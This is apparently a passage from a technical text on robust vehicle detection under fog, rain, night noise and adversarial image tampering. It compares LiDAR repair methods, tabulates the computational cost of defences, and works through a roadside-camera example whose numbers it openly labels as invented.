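In cooperative perception, a detector combines measurements from several vehicles or roadside sensors. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, studied this with LiDAR, which records a scene as a cloud of points. When they removed points around vehicles in a pattern taken from bad weather but kept every point on the vehicles, the detector lost 72 of its 326 correct detections. It lost 10 to 18 when they removed the same number of surrounding points at random.

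They then compared filters that delete suspected snow points, three ways of retraining the detector, and their own method, AWCR. AWCR leaves the detector unchanged, proposes small corrections to its boxes, and ranks the original and corrected boxes by how well the measured points support them. The scores are average precision for cars at an overlap threshold of 70%.

| | Rain | Snow | Freezing rain | All three |
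|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 45.8 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 25.7 |
| Filter first (DROR) | 37.4 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
| Filter first (DSOR) | 20.6 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 | 21.1 | 25.3 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuning with RCP-Mix | 38.5 | 21.5 | 28.7 | 27.6 |
| Fine-tuning with Robo3D-DIT | 44.2 | 25.3 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
| AWCR | 50.1 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

Both filters made detection worse in every condition, perhaps because they also delete surrounding points that the detector uses. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the overall score by only half a point, but it lowered the score by 11 points in rain and raised it by almost three in freezing rain. AWCR scored highest overall, though Robo3D-DIT beat it by two points at a looser overlap threshold of 50%. AWCR also roughly doubled the median processing time, from 294 to 584 milliseconds.

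### Counting the cost

The table measures computation in passes. A prediction pass runs one image through the network, and a training pass also computes the gradients. A pass through a restorer takes $r$ times as much computation as a prediction pass, and one denoising step takes $d$ times as much.

| Defence | Passes per training image | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 1 |
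| AugMix with consistency loss | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, $K$ attack steps | $K+1$ | 1 |
| RTDA, $K$ attack steps | $K+3$ | 1 |
| Ensemble of $M$ models | $M$ | $M$ |
| Soup of $M$ models | $M$ | 1 |
| One-pass restorer | 1, plus the restorer's training | $1+r$ |
| Diffusion repair, $T$ steps | 1, plus the diffusion model's training | $1+Td$ |

With the seven attack steps used in the medical study, RTDA takes about ten times as much computation as standard training. The developer does this only once, whereas an ensemble needs extra computation for every image.

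An example with invented numbers shows how much that matters. Suppose standard training takes 100 processor-hours and adversarial training with ten steps adds 1,000. A camera that takes 20 pictures a second produces 1.73 million a day. If one pass takes 12 milliseconds, the four extra models in an ensemble of five use 23 processor-hours a day. The ensemble's extra computation would reach 1,000 hours in about six weeks with one camera, or in about a day with 43.

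### A roadside camera with a 50-millisecond limit

One example is a roadside camera that must report vehicles within 50 milliseconds of taking each picture. Fog and sensor noise at night degrade its pictures, and someone may also alter them before they reach the detector. The timings and detection rates in this example are invented unless a source is cited.

Suppose reading the picture and sending the result take 10 milliseconds, a detector pass 12, a one-pass restorer 15 and one denoising step 20.

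| Option | Invented time (ms) |
|---|---|
| One detector, with any training method | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| Two detectors | 10 + 2 × 12 = 34 |
| Restorer, then one detector | 10 + 15 + 12 = 37 |
| Three detectors | 10 + 3 × 12 = 46 |
| Restorer, then detection on both versions | 10 + 15 + 2 × 12 = 49 |
| Four detectors | 10 + 4 × 12 = 58 |
| 100 denoising steps, then one detector | 10 + 100 × 20 + 12 = 2,022 |
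| Smoothing with 100 noisy copies | 10 + 100 × (20 + 12) = 3,210 |

The limit excludes the last three options. It also has to hold for slow frames. If some frames take 10% longer than usual, three detectors need 51 milliseconds and detection on both versions needs 54, so both options exceed it too. More processors could run several detectors or noisy copies in parallel, but the steps in a denoising chain can't run in parallel because each one starts from the previous one's output.

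Published timings support the same conclusion, although they come from different hardware and tasks. Gao and colleagues timed two versions of diffusion repair, and the faster one took 2.4 seconds per image, or 48 times the limit. The LiDAR detector that Ma and colleagues timed would exceed the limit even without AWCR.

A tight limit can also reduce robustness by requiring a smaller network. Among the classifiers that Mao and colleagues adversarially trained, the small EfficientNet-B0 had 61.8% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.1% and 47.4% for the much larger Swin-B.

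That leaves one detector with a suitable training method, a restorer with one detector, or two detectors. Four measurements on the real camera would help decide between them.

- The time for the slowest 1% of frames, on the device that will run the system.
- Detection in real fog at the site, separately for light and dense fog. The comparison for a restorer should be a detector trained on fog, not one trained only on clear images.
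- Detection in real night images, not artificially darkened ones.
- Detection under attacks on the whole system, including any restorer or mixing rule, within limits that match what an intruder could do.

Suppose the tests give these shares of vehicles detected, again invented. The pair mixes the weather-trained detector with the adversarially trained one.

| | Clear (%) | Fog (%) | Night noise (%) | Attack (%) | Average without attack (%) |
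|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 92 | 60 | 62 | 2 | 88.9 |
| Fog and noise training | 91 | 74 | 78 | 5 | 89.5 |
| Adversarial training | 84 | 55 | 76 | 48 | 81.9 |
| Restorer, then standard detector | 91 | 66 | 58 | 3 | 88.2 |
| Pair | 90 | 70 | 79 | 38 | 88.4 |

The average assumes that 90% of vehicles pass in clear conditions, 6% in fog and 4% in night noise. Fog and noise training raises this average by only 0.6 points over the standard detector, although it cuts the share of missed vehicles in fog from 40% to 26%. The pair has a lower average than the standard detector, even though it finds far more vehicles in both fog and night noise.

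Attacks don't belong in the average, because an attacker chooses when to act. If nobody can alter the images between camera and detector, for example because the camera signs them cryptographically, fog and noise training is the better choice on these figures. If someone could realistically alter them, the pair may be worth its four-point loss in fog. But the evidence for such mixtures comes from classifiers, so the developer would have to test whether mixtures also work when two detectors propose different boxes. Neither signing nor a small-radius attack test covers a sticker on a vehicle or dirt smeared on the lens.

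Reporting by condition also requires enough images of each condition. If two detectors are tested on separate samples, each needs about 1,000 vehicles in fog for the difference between a 74% and a 70% detection rate to reach two standard errors. A random sample of 10,000 vehicles would contain only about 600 in fog, so the developer should collect extra footage on foggy days. The developer should also count distinct vehicles, because successive frames of the same car add little information. An attacker could choose a foggy night, so the test set needs attacks on foggy and noisy images as well as on clear ones.
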